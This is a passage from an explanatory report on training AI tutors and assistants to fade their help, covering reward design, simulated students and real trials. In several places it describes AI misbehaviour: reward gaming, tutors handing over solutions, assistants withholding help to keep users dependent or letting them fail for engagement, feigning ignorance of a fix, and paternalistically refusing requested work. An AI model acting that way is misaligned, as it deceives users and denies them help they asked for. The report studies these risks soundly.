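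The developer would therefore need a simulated student that improves with practice, learns less from copying and forgets over time. The simulated drone pilots improved with practice but did neither of the other two. If a developer builds those two in by hand, how the tutor fades its help will depend on the developer's assumptions, as it did for the drone coach.

A longer conversation also makes it harder to tell which messages helped. EDUARDO's largest tutor sent between nine and ten messages per problem, so five problems would involve nearly 50 messages and only one final score. Adak, Hazra and colleagues describe the trade-off in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, an October 2026 review of language-model tutors. A separate reward for each reply is easier to learn from but easier to game, while a delayed reward is closer to real learning but noisier. With a simulated student, a developer could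 reduce the noise by copying the conversation at problem 3, much like the copied drone flights, giving a hint in only one copy, and comparing the final scores.

Using five problems per conversation would mean roughly five times as much text for the same number of rewards, but the extra computing looks manageable. A typical EDUARDO run of 100 training steps involved 25,600 conversations and about 410,000 post-test attempts. It took 10 to 12 hours on eight graphics processors, with additional machines running the student and the judge.

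A tutor rewarded for what students can do alone might still not fade its help. If hints on problem 5 didn't lower the final score, the tutor could keep giving them for the same reason that EDUARDO's tutors kept handing over solutions. For the tutor to learn to fade its help, either unnecessary help has to lower the student's test score or the developer has to penalize it.

### What simulated students leave out

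The simulated student in EDUARDO remembers its own words perfectly during the test and retains nothing afterwards. It doesn't get tired or bored, and it has no other demands on its time. Its instructions say that it will be tested and should cooperate with the teacher. A tutor can therefore ask it question after question without any risk that it will leave for another chatbot. It also doesn't need encouragement, which may be why affirmations stayed at about 2% of the tutor's moves.

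Many simulated students are capable models that researchers have told to act confused, and they may stop acting confused as soon as the tutor says anything sensible. Macina and colleagues avoided this weakness in EDUARDO by giving the student no such instruction. Its mistakes are real failures on problems it can't reliably solve, though they may not be the mistakes a 12-year-old would make.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones, using online chats in which human tutors helped middle-school students with math. At each student turn, a model wrote the next message, and the researchers compared it with what the real student had written.

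When the real student made a mistake, a model with instructions adapted from TutorRL made the same mistake about 2% of the time. Models trained on real students' messages did so 5% to 8% of the time, and a model given a summary of the student's behavior in that same conversation did so only 19% of the time. The models given only instructions also answered correctly too often.

This is a strict test, since even the same student might make a different mistake on another day. The model with TutorRL's instructions was also GPT-4.1, a stronger model than the Llama student that TutorRL and EDUARDO used. The results don't prove that those tutors learned the wrong lessons, but they give good reason to check with real students, because a tutor that has practiced only on a language model's mistakes may not respond well to a person's.

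Simulated students may also rank tutors differently from real ones. In the TutorRL experiments, two versions of LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, raised the simulated student's solve rate by only 1.5 and 4.3 points, less than an ordinary small model did. But *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports better results from a UK classroom trial in which human tutors supervised LearnLM's messages. Students who had LearnLM's help got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students whose human tutor had no AI. The margins of error overlap, and the supervision may have helped. Still, a developer relying on the simulated solve rate might have rejected LearnLM before testing it with real students.

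### A five-month trial in schools

Evidence from real learners is scarce. Adak and colleagues classified 88 studies of language-model tutoring published up to August 2026. Of these, 77 assessed the quality of the tutoring, 10 measured whether people learned, and one tested transfer or later retention. Fifteen of the studies trained or optimized a model specifically for tutoring, and only one of those measured human learning.

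That study is a randomized trial reported in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). High-school students in Taipei took a five-month Python course in 2025, and the researchers analyzed results for 770 of them from ten schools. All the students had the same chatbot, which had instructions not to give answers until a student had made a substantial effort. The researchers randomly assigned each student either a fixed series of practice problems, ordered from easy to hard, or a series that a program chose as the student went along.

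Ordinary Bayesian knowledge tracing would have worked badly here. Students rarely got a program right on the first try, often because of a typing error, so a method that looked only at right and wrong first answers would have concluded that nobody ever mastered anything. Chung and colleagues used more of the available evidence:

1. The program keeps many possible descriptions of each student. Each one combines a starting skill, a maximum skill and a learning speed.
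2. After each problem, a language model estimates how many serious attempts the student made and how productively they used the chatbot. Asking what a line of code does counts as more productive than asking for the answer.
3. The program gives more weight to the descriptions that fit this evidence.
4. It simulates many possible series of upcoming problems at four levels of difficulty, picks the series with the best predicted result, and assigns the first problem in it. After that problem, it repeats the process.

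This program does what EDUARDO's training couldn't, because it chooses each problem partly for its effect on later ones.

At the end of the course, the students took an in-person written exam without digital devices. Those with the adaptive series scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a margin of error from about 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.22, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Adaptive practice may help beginners most because a fixed series suits the average student and moves at the wrong pace for many others.

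The two groups completed nearly the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive series spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues estimate that this extra effort accounts for almost all of the gain. But they didn't randomly assign effort, so something else could have increased both effort and exam scores.

The trial shows that a system can plan across many problems and improve how well people do without it. It doesn't show that an AI can learn when to fade its help, because the chatbot followed the same rules for both groups throughout the course. The program was also trained to achieve high predicted performance, without using the exam results. The predictions came from a model of learning that the researchers had adjusted with data from an earlier pilot.

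The program also decided what each student worked on next, which a general-purpose assistant can't do. The students had to complete the problems to get a certificate they wanted. An assistant could offer the office worker a practice formula of the right difficulty after fixing her report, but she could ignore it.

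## How does a reward for independence conflict with a reward for finishing the task?

Fading has immediate drawbacks. The office worker takes longer over her report, makes mistakes that a finished formula would have prevented, and may rate the assistant lower. The benefit, being able to repair formulas alone, may not show for weeks. A reward for finishing the task reflects all of these drawbacks and usually none of the benefit. In Shen and colleagues' car-racing study, for example, such a reward would have favored full help over fading.

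Rewarding an assistant for high user ratings also conflicts with rewarding it for independence. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested designs that make people think before accepting an AI's advice, and found that the more a design reduced overreliance, the less acceptable people tended to find it. Too much friction can also make people worse at the task itself, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

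*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Anthropic's assistant Claude. The study flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal decisions and value judgments, and these got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This is only indirect evidence about fading, because the study doesn't count ordinary loss of skill as harm and few users leave ratings. But it shows that people can prefer replies that may not serve them well later.

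### An invented example with ten tasks

Suppose a user brings ten similar tasks to an assistant, and each task gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it turns out. Afterwards, the user takes a test without the assistant. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Always answering | Fading |
|---|---|---|
| Score on each of tasks 1–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Score on each of tasks 5–10 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Total for the ten tasks | 10.0 | 7.8 |
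| Test without the assistant | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the reward counts only the tasks, always answering wins by 2.2. Now suppose the developer adds the test score, multiplied by a weight w:

Always answering: 10.0 + 0.3w

Fading: 7.8 + 0.8w

Fading scores 0.5 higher on the test, so it earns more total reward only if 0.5w is more than 2.2. The test's weight, w, must therefore be more than 4.4 times the weight of a completed task.

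One way to choose w is to estimate how many similar tasks the user will later face alone. If she will face five, and each matters as much as a task does now, w should be about 5, which is high enough to justify fading. If she will face only two, w is too low to justify it.

The weight needed for fading to win also depends on whether the developer totals or averages the task scores. If the reward used the average instead of the total, the gap between the two methods would be 0.22 rather than 2.2, and fading would win with any weight above 0.44. We therefore learn little from knowing only that a system gives independence a weight of 1.

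### Discounting and the end of the episode

Discounting later rewards, as the Value of Independence does, means the reward for independence needs a larger weight to favor fading. With a discount of 0.9 per task, task 1 counts in full, task 2 counts for 0.9, task 3 for 0.81, and a test right after task 10 for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

With discounting, always answering earns 6.51 on the ten tasks and fading earns 4.83, a gap of 1.68. Fading's advantage on the test shrinks from 0.5w to 0.5 × 0.35w, or about 0.174w. Fading therefore earns more overall only if w is more than about 9.7, over twice the weight it needed before. Discounting hurts fading because its biggest losses come in the early tasks, which count most, and its gain comes last. If the test came five steps later, w would have to be above 16.

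Discounting can reflect the developer's impatience, but it can also represent the chance that the interaction ends, as Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*. A discount of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance that the user leaves after each task, which would give her only a 35% chance of still being there for the test.

If the training episode ends after task 10, the reward never includes the test, so giving the test more weight has no effect. Macina and colleagues give this as the reason their tutor stopped asking students to work alone.

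A developer can get around this by attaching the later result to the earlier reply. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using records of completed sessions. If someone got help with a topic and later answered a test question on it, the program credited the test result to the earlier help. The reward for each piece of help then included its later effect, so the program didn't have to look ahead. However, somebody has to run the tests first, and a user's other experiences in the meantime will also affect the result.

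Another option is to simulate what happens later. In *RLHS* (2025), a person or a language model rates a chatbot's advice only after seeing a simulated outcome. The paper applies this to chatbots that advise customers, where the outcome is whether a choice suits the customer. To use it for fading, a developer would have to simulate what the office worker can do in week six, which requires the realistic model of a learner that current tutors lack.

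### Three ways to combine the goals

The simplest way to combine the two rewards is a weighted sum, like the one in the ten-task example. *Proximal State Nudging* also used one in its joint score. A weighted sum fixes how much finished work a given amount of learning is worth, whatever the work is. With a weight of 10, a rise of 0.5 on the test is worth five tasks, so the assistant would accept four completely failed reports in exchange for that rise. The formula treats four failed reports the same as forty reports that were each slightly late, though the worker's manager wouldn't. It also applies the same weight on a quiet afternoon as an hour before a deadline, unless the developer changes it for each situation.

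A developer could instead set a minimum score for the tasks and maximize independence above it. In the example, a minimum average of 0.75 would allow fading, which averages 0.78, and fading would then win on its test score without any weight. But an average can hide a complete failure, since nine tasks at 0.85 and one at zero still average 0.765. If every task had to reach 0.75, the assistant couldn't let the user struggle on the first four, which is when she learns from her mistakes. It would have to keep answering until she could reach 0.75 alone, and she might never get there because of all those answers. A minimum also gives the assistant no reason to exceed it, so the assistant would let a perfect report slip to 0.75 for a tiny gain on the test.

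Part of this problem disappears if the minimum applies to the finished report rather than to the worker's own attempt. She could try the repair for a few minutes, and the assistant would then correct whatever was still wrong. The finished report would be correct, and the only drawback would be the extra time, which would need its own limit. But she might just wait for the correction. Students who used Roll and colleagues' Help Tutor spent longer on each hint without learning more geometry.

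The last option is to offer two modes, one that rewards the assistant for finishing work and one that rewards it for making users more independent. The user chooses the mode, so the assistant doesn't have to guess whether she wants to learn. But users may still choose immediate help over learning. The chess students with a help button asked for more help as the course went on, even though they could tell that it wasn't teaching them. If most people stay in the mode for finished work, the reward won't discourage dependence in most conversations.

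The default mode would probably matter a lot. Buçinca and colleagues found that when people had to click to see an AI's advice, those less inclined toward effortful thinking clicked only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. People who don't click for advice may not switch modes either.

### Training for accuracy or for learning

Buçinca and colleagues trained policies on a weighted sum and tested them on people. For each question, participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises for them. The policy could offer no help, an explanation alone, or a recommendation with an explanation, shown either automatically or on request. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the questions.

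The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help and recorded the results. They then used this formula for the reward:

Reward = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later without help

The policy learns to maximize only accuracy on the current question when λ is 0, and only performance on the later test of learning when λ is 1. The researchers made separate policies for people who scored low and high on "need for cognition", a measure of how inclined someone is toward effortful thinking. They tested the policies in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people.

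| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy gave better accuracy than the learning policy | Only for people high in need for cognition | For both groups |
| Learning policy gave better learning than the accuracy policy | Only for people low in need for cognition | For neither group |

Accuracy was much easier to improve than learning. The researchers think the signal from the test was weak and that none of the four kinds of help taught people reliably. The second experiment also had fewer practice questions, so people had less chance to learn. The accuracy policy succeeded partly because the program knew when the AI's recommendation was wrong, which a real assistant wouldn't know, and often withheld help in those cases.

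The second experiment also included a combined policy with λ at 0.5. It did about as well on accuracy as the accuracy policy and about as well on learning as the learning policy, with no significant differences. But no policy differed significantly from any other in how much people learned, so the result doesn't prove that one assistant can serve both goals without a sacrifice. The experiment couldn't show how much accuracy would have to be given up for a real gain in learning.

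In the second experiment, participants high in need for cognition felt they had learned more with the accuracy and combined policies than with the learning policy, although their test results showed no such difference.

### Relying on what people know or teaching them more

Noti and colleagues model the conflict mathematically in a setting where the person always makes the final decision. An algorithm chooses which medical tests a doctor should use, and the doctor interprets the results to estimate a patient's risk. The algorithm can choose only tests the doctor already understands, or include a more informative one that she will misread at first.

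In the example, each of three tests has a true weight, which is how much its result should affect the estimate. The doctor has her own beliefs about these weights.

| | True weight | Doctor's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Test 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Test 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

A test that the doctor doesn't use adds the square of its true weight to her error, because she misses that information. A test that she does use adds the square of the difference between its true weight and her estimate of it.

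If she uses only tests 2 and 3, leaving out test 1 adds 0.09 to her error and slightly misreading test 3 adds 0.0025, for a total of 0.0925. If she uses all three, badly misreading test 1 adds 0.25 instead of 0.09, for a total of 0.2525. For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore leave out test 1, even though it is the most informative.

Now suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. From the second patient on, her error is zero with all three tests and 0.09 per patient without test 1. After two patients, teaching still has the higher total error, 0.2525 against 0.1825. After three, it has the lower total, 0.2525 against 0.2725. If the patients continue indefinitely and the algorithm discounts later errors, teaching gives the lower total only when the discount factor is above 0.64.

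Teaching a slower learner is worthwhile only with a discount closer to 1. In another of the paper's examples, the algorithm chooses between a more informative measurement and a more familiar one. For someone who learns the more informative one in a single use, teaching it is the better choice when the discount is above about 0.61. For someone whose error shrinks by only 10% with each use, the discount must be above about 0.89. An assistant with a discount of 0.8 would therefore teach the fast learner but let the slow one stay with the familiar measurement, though the slow learner might need the teaching more.

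Noti and colleagues also prove that the algorithm never gains by switching plans partway. If the unfamiliar test is worth teaching, the algorithm should include it from the first patient, because waiting only delays the benefit. This seems to be a reason not to give the office worker finished formulas for a few weeks before starting to teach her.

The proof assumes that a mistake is equally harmful every time, but the worker may have a deadline this week and a free afternoon next week. It also assumes that each use teaches the doctor something without any preparation, but beginners often learn more after studying a full solution, which is a good reason to change plans. And the algorithm decides which information to show, not how much of the work to do, so the proof doesn't rule out fading.

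### When people delegate more because it works

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a user who decides, based on results, how much to delegate to an AI. The user's skill, S, and the share of tasks she delegates, D, change over time, while the AI's skill, A, stays fixed. All three range from 0 to 1. The error on a task is the square of 1 minus the skill of the user or AI that does it.

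Change in skill = S × (1 − S) × [(1 − D) × (1 − S) − k × D × S]

Change in delegation = r × D × (1 − D) × [(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

In the first formula, her skill rises when she does tasks herself and falls from lack of practice when she delegates them, and k sets how fast it decays. In the second, she delegates more whenever the AI's error is smaller than hers, and r sets how fast she adjusts.

Under these formulas, two similar people can end up with opposite outcomes. Suppose the paper's standard settings apply, with an AI skill of 0.5, k of 2 and r of 3, and both people start with a skill of 0.4. One delegates 20% of her tasks at first. Her skill passes the AI's, so she delegates less and less, and in the long run she becomes fully skilled and works alone. The other starts by delegating 30%. Her skill rises to about 0.44, but her delegation rises faster, so she soon gets too little practice.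 In the long run, she delegates everything and has no skill left.

The second person sees no sign of a problem at the start, because delegating 30% of the tasks lowers her average error from 0.36 to about 0.33. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually make more errors than if she had never used it, even if she benefits at first. A more capable AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely, because the person must improve more before her own work beats the AI's.

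The long-term loss depends on the model's assumption that a person who practices alone eventually becomes perfect and the AI never does, which often won't hold. If an assistant already repairs nearly every lookup formula correctly, the worker can't do much better. She could lose the skill completely and her reports would hardly suffer, as long as she still had the assistant.

The model is also deliberately simple. A person either does a task alone or hands it over completely, so the model leaves out hints. Huang and Vishnoi haven't fitted it to data from real people. In a version where people also learn from the AI's output, skill no longer falls to zero, but people can still end up with low skill and delegate heavily.

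One remedy they consider is to add a penalty to every delegated task. If the AI's skill is 0.9, its error is 0.01. Adding a penalty of 0.24 raises this to 0.25, so the person delegates as though the AI's skill were 0.5. A developer could do the same in training by subtracting a small amount from the reward for each finished answer. The penalty would apply immediately, so neither discounting nor the end of the episode could remove it. But the developer would have to guess in advance how much practice is worth, and might penalize an answer to someone who had nothing to learn from the task.

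### Holding back to keep users engaged

An assistant can also learn to withhold help without any reward for independence. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated an assistant that gives less advice so that the user keeps paying attention to it. They compare an assistant that advises too often to a car that warns its driver about collisions every time she parks in her own garage. She starts ignoring the warnings and then misses one she needs.

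In the simulation, the user always makes the right decision in familiar situations but is right only 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always correct, but the user doesn't always follow it. The chance that she does is called her engagement, and it changes as follows:

- If she would have been right anyway, unnecessary advice reduces her engagement by 30%.
- If the advice saves her from a mistake, her engagement rises by 30% of the distance to 1.
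- If she makes a mistake after ignoring advice or getting none, her engagement rises by the same amount.

Suppose a user's engagement is 0.4. An unnecessary tip lowers it to 0.28, while a tip that prevents an error raises it to 0.58. The assistant plans ahead and earns a reward for each correct decision, so it gives advice only in unfamiliar situations.

In one run of 100 decisions, the user got 91% right with this assistant, compared with 85% with one that always gave advice and 77% with one that never did. Across a larger set of simulations with the same settings, the advantage over constant advice was smaller, at 86.6% against 83.6%.

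This resembles contingent help, because the assistant steps back when the user is doing well. But the simulated user never learns, and at the end she would still get only 30% of the unfamiliar decisions right without advice. The assistant holds back partly so that she will rely on it later. A developer who saw the assistant helping less and the user succeeding more could mistake this for successful fading. Testing the user without help in unfamiliar situations would reveal the difference.

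The rule that a mistake made without advice raises engagement could also create a worse incentive, since an assistant rewarded directly for engagement could benefit from letting the user fail now and then. Steyvers and Mayer's assistant loses reward for every wrong decision, which discourages this. No behavioral study has yet tested their assumptions about how engagement changes.

### When the conflict disappears

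Some teaching barely lowers the task scores. For example, the assistant could give the worker a finished formula and add one sentence: "The dollar signs stop the range from moving when you copy it." Suppose that reading this lowers each of the ten task scores from 1.0 to 0.98 and raises the final test score from 0.3 to 0.4. The task scores fall by 0.2 in total and the test score rises by 0.1, so the explanation is worthwhile if the test score's weight is above 2, less than half the weight that fading needed. However, the explanation teaches much less than fading, and it teaches nothing if she skips it.

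Buçinca and colleagues' first experiment may include a case like this. People low in need for cognition learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, and their accuracy during practice was not significantly lower. The second experiment did not replicate the gain in learning.

The conflict is also small when answers save little time. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that in Shen and Tamkin's trial of 52 developers, those with AI learned less on average but didn't finish significantly faster. A trial of this size could easily miss a modest saving in time, and writing code with a newer model may be much faster.

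Teaching has more time to produce a benefit when the skill recurs often, but only if the user's skill improves the finished work. In the original ten-task example it doesn't, because the assistant scores 1.0 without the user's help, so fading falls another 0.1 behind with every further task. In Noti and colleagues' model, the doctor always makes the estimate, so what she learns improves every later result, and teaching is ahead from the third patient without any separate reward for independence.

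The office worker could be in the doctor's position if the assistant sometimes gets her formula wrong because it can't see the whole spreadsheet. Suppose an assistant that always answers scores 0.9 per task, while one that fades its help scores 0.6 on each of the first four tasks and 1.0 after that, because by then she catches the errors herself. Fading falls 1.2 behind over the first four tasks, then gains 0.1 per task, so its total is higher from task 17 onward. Getting there takes about four months if she writes the report weekly and 17 years if she writes it once a year.

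Even then, discounting can prevent the assistant from learning to fade. With a discount factor of 0.9 per task, the early losses add up to 1.03 and the later gains to only 0.66, however long she keeps using the assistant. In this example, the gains outweigh the losses only if the discount factor is above about 0.93.

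## When should an assistant keep helping instead of fading?

These calculations leave out what the office worker wants. A student who signs up for a course has agreed to be taught and expects the teacher to hold back some answers, but the worker only asked for a formula. If the assistant could write it in seconds but gives her a hint instead, the developer is withholding a service because it thinks she would be better off learning. The main objection to fading outside education is that this is paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good.

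If a client asked an accountant to prepare a tax return and got a hint about deductions instead, the accountant would soon lose the client. The client may be able to learn about deductions but has decided to spend money instead of time. The worker may have made a similar decision about lookup formulas, and she knows things the assistant doesn't, such as whether she is leaving the job next month.

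Training could also make the assistant dishonest. A reward for users' later unaided performance doesn't require the assistant to tell them that it is holding back. The assistant could pretend not to know the fix and earn the same reward as if it had openly offered a hint. If it openly offers a hint, the worker can at least insist on the formula or go elsewhere.

### Tools that people keep

The objection is weaker when the person wants to learn, and stronger when the help is a normal part of how they work. Pea separates these cases by distinguishing scaffolding from distributed intelligence. Nobody expects people to learn to reach the next floor without stairs, and scientists who study global warming with visualization software don't plan to give it up. Pea points out that much work of this kind would be impossible without computers, so it makes little sense to ask whether people could do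 it alone.

He also jokingly imagines a history in which educators designed the personal computer and insisted that its functions fade until users could work without it. People often do better by learning to set up their own supports, and from that point of view he calls fading "somewhat Puritanical".

Pea isn't against fading, though. He worries that students who use science software may only repeat the phrases its menus supply. He compares them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following its owner's unintended cues. To rule this out, researchers would have to see what the students can do without the software.

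For any particular tool, Pea suggests weighing the risk of losing it against the effort of learning to work without it. A simple version of this comparison says that learning is worthwhile if:

chance of being without the tool × number of times the task comes up × loss each time > effort of learning

Suppose the worker's assistant is unavailable one Monday in 50, and the report then takes her two extra hours. Over 50 weekly reports, she can expect to lose two hours. Learning about dollar signs would be worthwhile if it took her one hour. If she wrote the report once a year, she would lose about two and a half minutes a year on average, so she might as well keep asking.

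In 2004, Pea expected reliable, always-on internet access to strengthen the case for keeping the tool. But each outage can cause a greater loss as outages become rarer, because people get less practice working without the tool.

The comparison also leaves out the skill people need while the tool is working. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, participants trusted AI output if they could read it, compare it with what they already knew and test it. Someone who doesn't know how ranges work can test a spreadsheet formula but can do little to check it by reading it.

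### A calculator, a screen reader, a translator and a doctor

A shopkeeper who adds up the day's sales on a calculator has little reason to practice long addition, but a child who is learning to add needs to do some of it by hand. The calculator is the same in both cases, so a developer deciding whether to fade help has to consider the user as well as the tool.

A screen reader is software that reads the text on a screen aloud, mainly for blind people. Fading it would take away the user's access to the page, and no amount of practice would make up for that. An AI assistant that describes charts to a blind user does a similar job. She would ask for the same help every day and never need less of it, which could look like dependence in the assistant's records. If the assistant faded its help by default, she might have to reveal her disability to get a full description.

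Whether a translation assistant should fade its help depends on the user's plans. A tourist who needs to read menus for a week probably wants translations. Someone who has moved to the country may want to learn the language, and could ask for hints when reading a neighbor's messages. The same person would still want a full translation of a lease before signing it.

A doctor who uses AI to find growths in the bowel may have to work when the system is down. In the study described earlier, experienced doctors found fewer growths without AI than they had before they started using it. A missed growth harms the patient, so whether to stay able to work without AI shouldn't depend only on the doctor's preference. A hospital could reasonably require doctors to keep that skill.

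Even so, the system shouldn't fade its help during real examinations, because it would be hiding a growth it had found. The doctor could practice on recordings instead. She would also need to keep practicing as long as she did the job, whereas fading is meant to end once the learner can work alone.

### Four tests for deciding when to fade

These examples suggest four things to consider: what the user says they want, whether they would approve of their reliance if they thought about it, how much harm they would suffer without the tool, and how often they need the skill. The table covers all of these except whether the user would approve, which is harder to guess from outside.

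| User | Likely goal | Harm if the tool fails | How often the skill comes up | Suitable help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind person with a screen reader | Read the page | Loses access | Constantly | Always full help |
| Shopkeeper with a calculator | Get the right total | Slower work, some errors | Daily | Full help |
| Tourist with a translator | Get through the week | Inconvenience | Rarely after the trip | Full help |
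| New resident with a translator | Often to learn the language | Trouble with daily life | Daily | Hints if she wants them, full help with important documents |
| Doctor with a detection system | Treat the patient | Missed disease | Daily | Full help with patients, regular practice without it |
| Office worker with a lookup formula | Send the report | A late report | Weekly | The formula, with an offer to teach |

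A developer should first ask whether the user could learn the skill through practice. A blind user needs a screen reader constantly and loses a great deal without it, so a developer who considered only frequency and harm would choose to fade it, even though fading would teach her nothing.

The easiest test is the user's stated goal, but most requests don't include one. "Fix this formula" could come from someone who wants to understand the fault or from someone who only wants it fixed. The assistant can ask, but asking before every answer would be tiresome.

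Asking people whether they are happy with how they use AI may not help much either. Nearly all the developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* said that AI creates dependence in general, but nearly all denied being dependent themselves. One described colleagues as "hostage to a prompt" but said he had no such problem. One exception was a developer who said that losing access to Claude and having to use only GPT would "wreck" them.

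Nobody tested these developers without AI, so the interviews can't show who was right, and some of those who denied being dependent may well have been correct. But if people tend to see the problem only in others, an assistant that asked "Do you rely on me too much?" would mostly get the answer "no". A specific question would work better, such as "This is the fifth time this range has moved. Would you like to learn how to stop it?"

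### What developers say about reliance

Anthropic's policy uses the second test. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and the company also uses it in training. The document accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Its example, which is close to the spreadsheet case, is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it.

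They make an exception for people who have said they want to improve, and other cases where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. Hints would fit this policy if the worker mentioned in the first week that she wanted to get better at spreadsheets. If she said nothing, Claude should normally give her the formula.

Claude may find it hard to tell whether a user who makes the same request five times is stuck in a habit she would like to break or has decided the skill isn't worth her time. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic or dishonest, so it shouldn't secretly give worse help, but it can offer to teach her. They also warn that refusing to help is never automatically the safe choice, and that Claude's behavior may not always match the document.

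OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users can't change, from defaults, which they can. If fading were one of these defaults, the worker could turn it off by asking for finished formulas. OpenAI also says it intends to optimize replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. This doesn't settle whether the worker would benefit more from a quick report or a new skill.

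OpenAI also gives a practical reason for caution: a model rarely has information about the user's full situation or what they will do with the answer. A human tutor who met the worker every Monday would know much more about both.

When AI companies measure reliance, they may be measuring emotional attachment rather than lost skill. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. OpenAI defines this as signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

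In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues also didn't treat extensive technical use as dependency without other evidence of a problem, even when an exchange about a complex task ran to 100 messages. The office worker would raise no concern under either definition, though she can't repair her formula and might have learned to by now without the assistant. Neither definition is wrong for its purpose, but a low rate of emotional reliance doesn't measure how many people are losing skills.

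### Study mode

Some developers let users choose to be taught. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a ChatGPT setting, designed mainly for college students, that replaces finished answers with hints, guiding questions and short quizzes. Turning it on is a form of consent, so the setting largely avoids the charge of paternalism.

A student can also withdraw that consent at any time. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reports that when a student asks for the answer in study mode, ChatGPT reminds them that working it out is a better way to learn. But students can switch study mode off mid-conversation and get the answer anyway.

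At its launch, study mode adapted to the user's level, based on questions about what they knew and, if they allowed it, on earlier chats. According to *ChatGPT Edu study mode now available*, a notice from California State University, Northridge, it also starts with simple material and makes it more complex as the student progresses. But harder material doesn't necessarily mean less help, since a student could get as many hints on the last topic as on the first.

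Neither description mentions reducing help as the student improves, so study mode, as OpenAI introduced it, withholds answers but doesn't offer planned fading. In July 2025, OpenAI was still exploring ways to track a student's progress across conversations, which would make fading easier. OpenAI ran the mode on written instructions to an ordinary model so that it could make changes quickly, accepting that the mode would sometimes behave inconsistently. It planned to train the behavior into its main models later.

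The announcement quotes students who liked the mode, including one who finally understood a difficult topic after three hours, but it reports no test scores. In the high-school mathematics trial, students who used a similar product, GPT Tutor, did no better on the exam than students without AI. Withholding answers may therefore not be enough to make people more capable.

### How people react when they can't get an answer

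People who don't get the answer they want may lose interest or find another way to get it. In *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) favor "instructional friction", or deliberately withholding answers so that students have to think. But they warn that students often give superficial replies just to get past prompts meant to make them think. The paper discusses teaching principles and doesn't measure how often this happens.

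Two studies from earlier sections suggest how people might react to less help. In Hou and colleagues' programming test, people found the tutor that only asked questions more frustrating than the one that gave answers, and many of the developers METR surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Neither study ran long enough to show whether people lost motivation or switched to a less restrictive assistant.

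Fading could still raise the average score even if some users left for an assistant that always answered. In the invented ten-task example, users scored 0.8 on the final test after fading, 0.3 after finished answers, and 0.4 after finished answers with a short explanation. If half the users left the fading assistant, the average would be 0.55. It would drop to 0.4, the score with short explanations, only if 80% left.

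A company probably wouldn't accept losing half its users for this. The people who left might also be the ones who found the work hardest, so the average could improve while those who most needed help got none of the benefit.

### Leaving decisions to the user

An assistant can also hold back because it can't predict what the user wants next. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant called Empower to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. Empower isn't trained to make the programmer more skilled.

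Empowerment here means how much a person's next action affects what happens later. For someone writing a program, Ellis and colleagues define it as follows:

Empowerment = I(what the person writes next ; later text | text so far)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one thing by observing another. If the programmer is about to type a closing bracket that everyone would expect, we learn almost nothing new about the finished program from seeing her type it, so her empowerment at that point is low. Her empowerment is higher when she is about to choose between two ways of sorting a list.

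This quantity is hard to calculate, so they use the fact that it can't be larger than the uncertainty about what she will write next. Text that is easy to predict must therefore have low empowerment, and the assistant may as well write it. Training works like this:

1. The program takes a solution to a coding problem and cuts it off at a random point. Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 problems, with solutions written by a language model in place of a human.
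2. Another language model estimates how likely the next stretch of the solution is, given the text so far.
3. The program keeps the longest stretch whose overall probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write that stretch and stop.

Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.30. The first three together have a probability of 0.90, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.27. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to write the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

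In tests with a simulated programmer, Empower raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192% over a more conventionally trained assistant. Ellis and colleagues then tried it with 18 people, who worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training and with a length limit on its suggestions.

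| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
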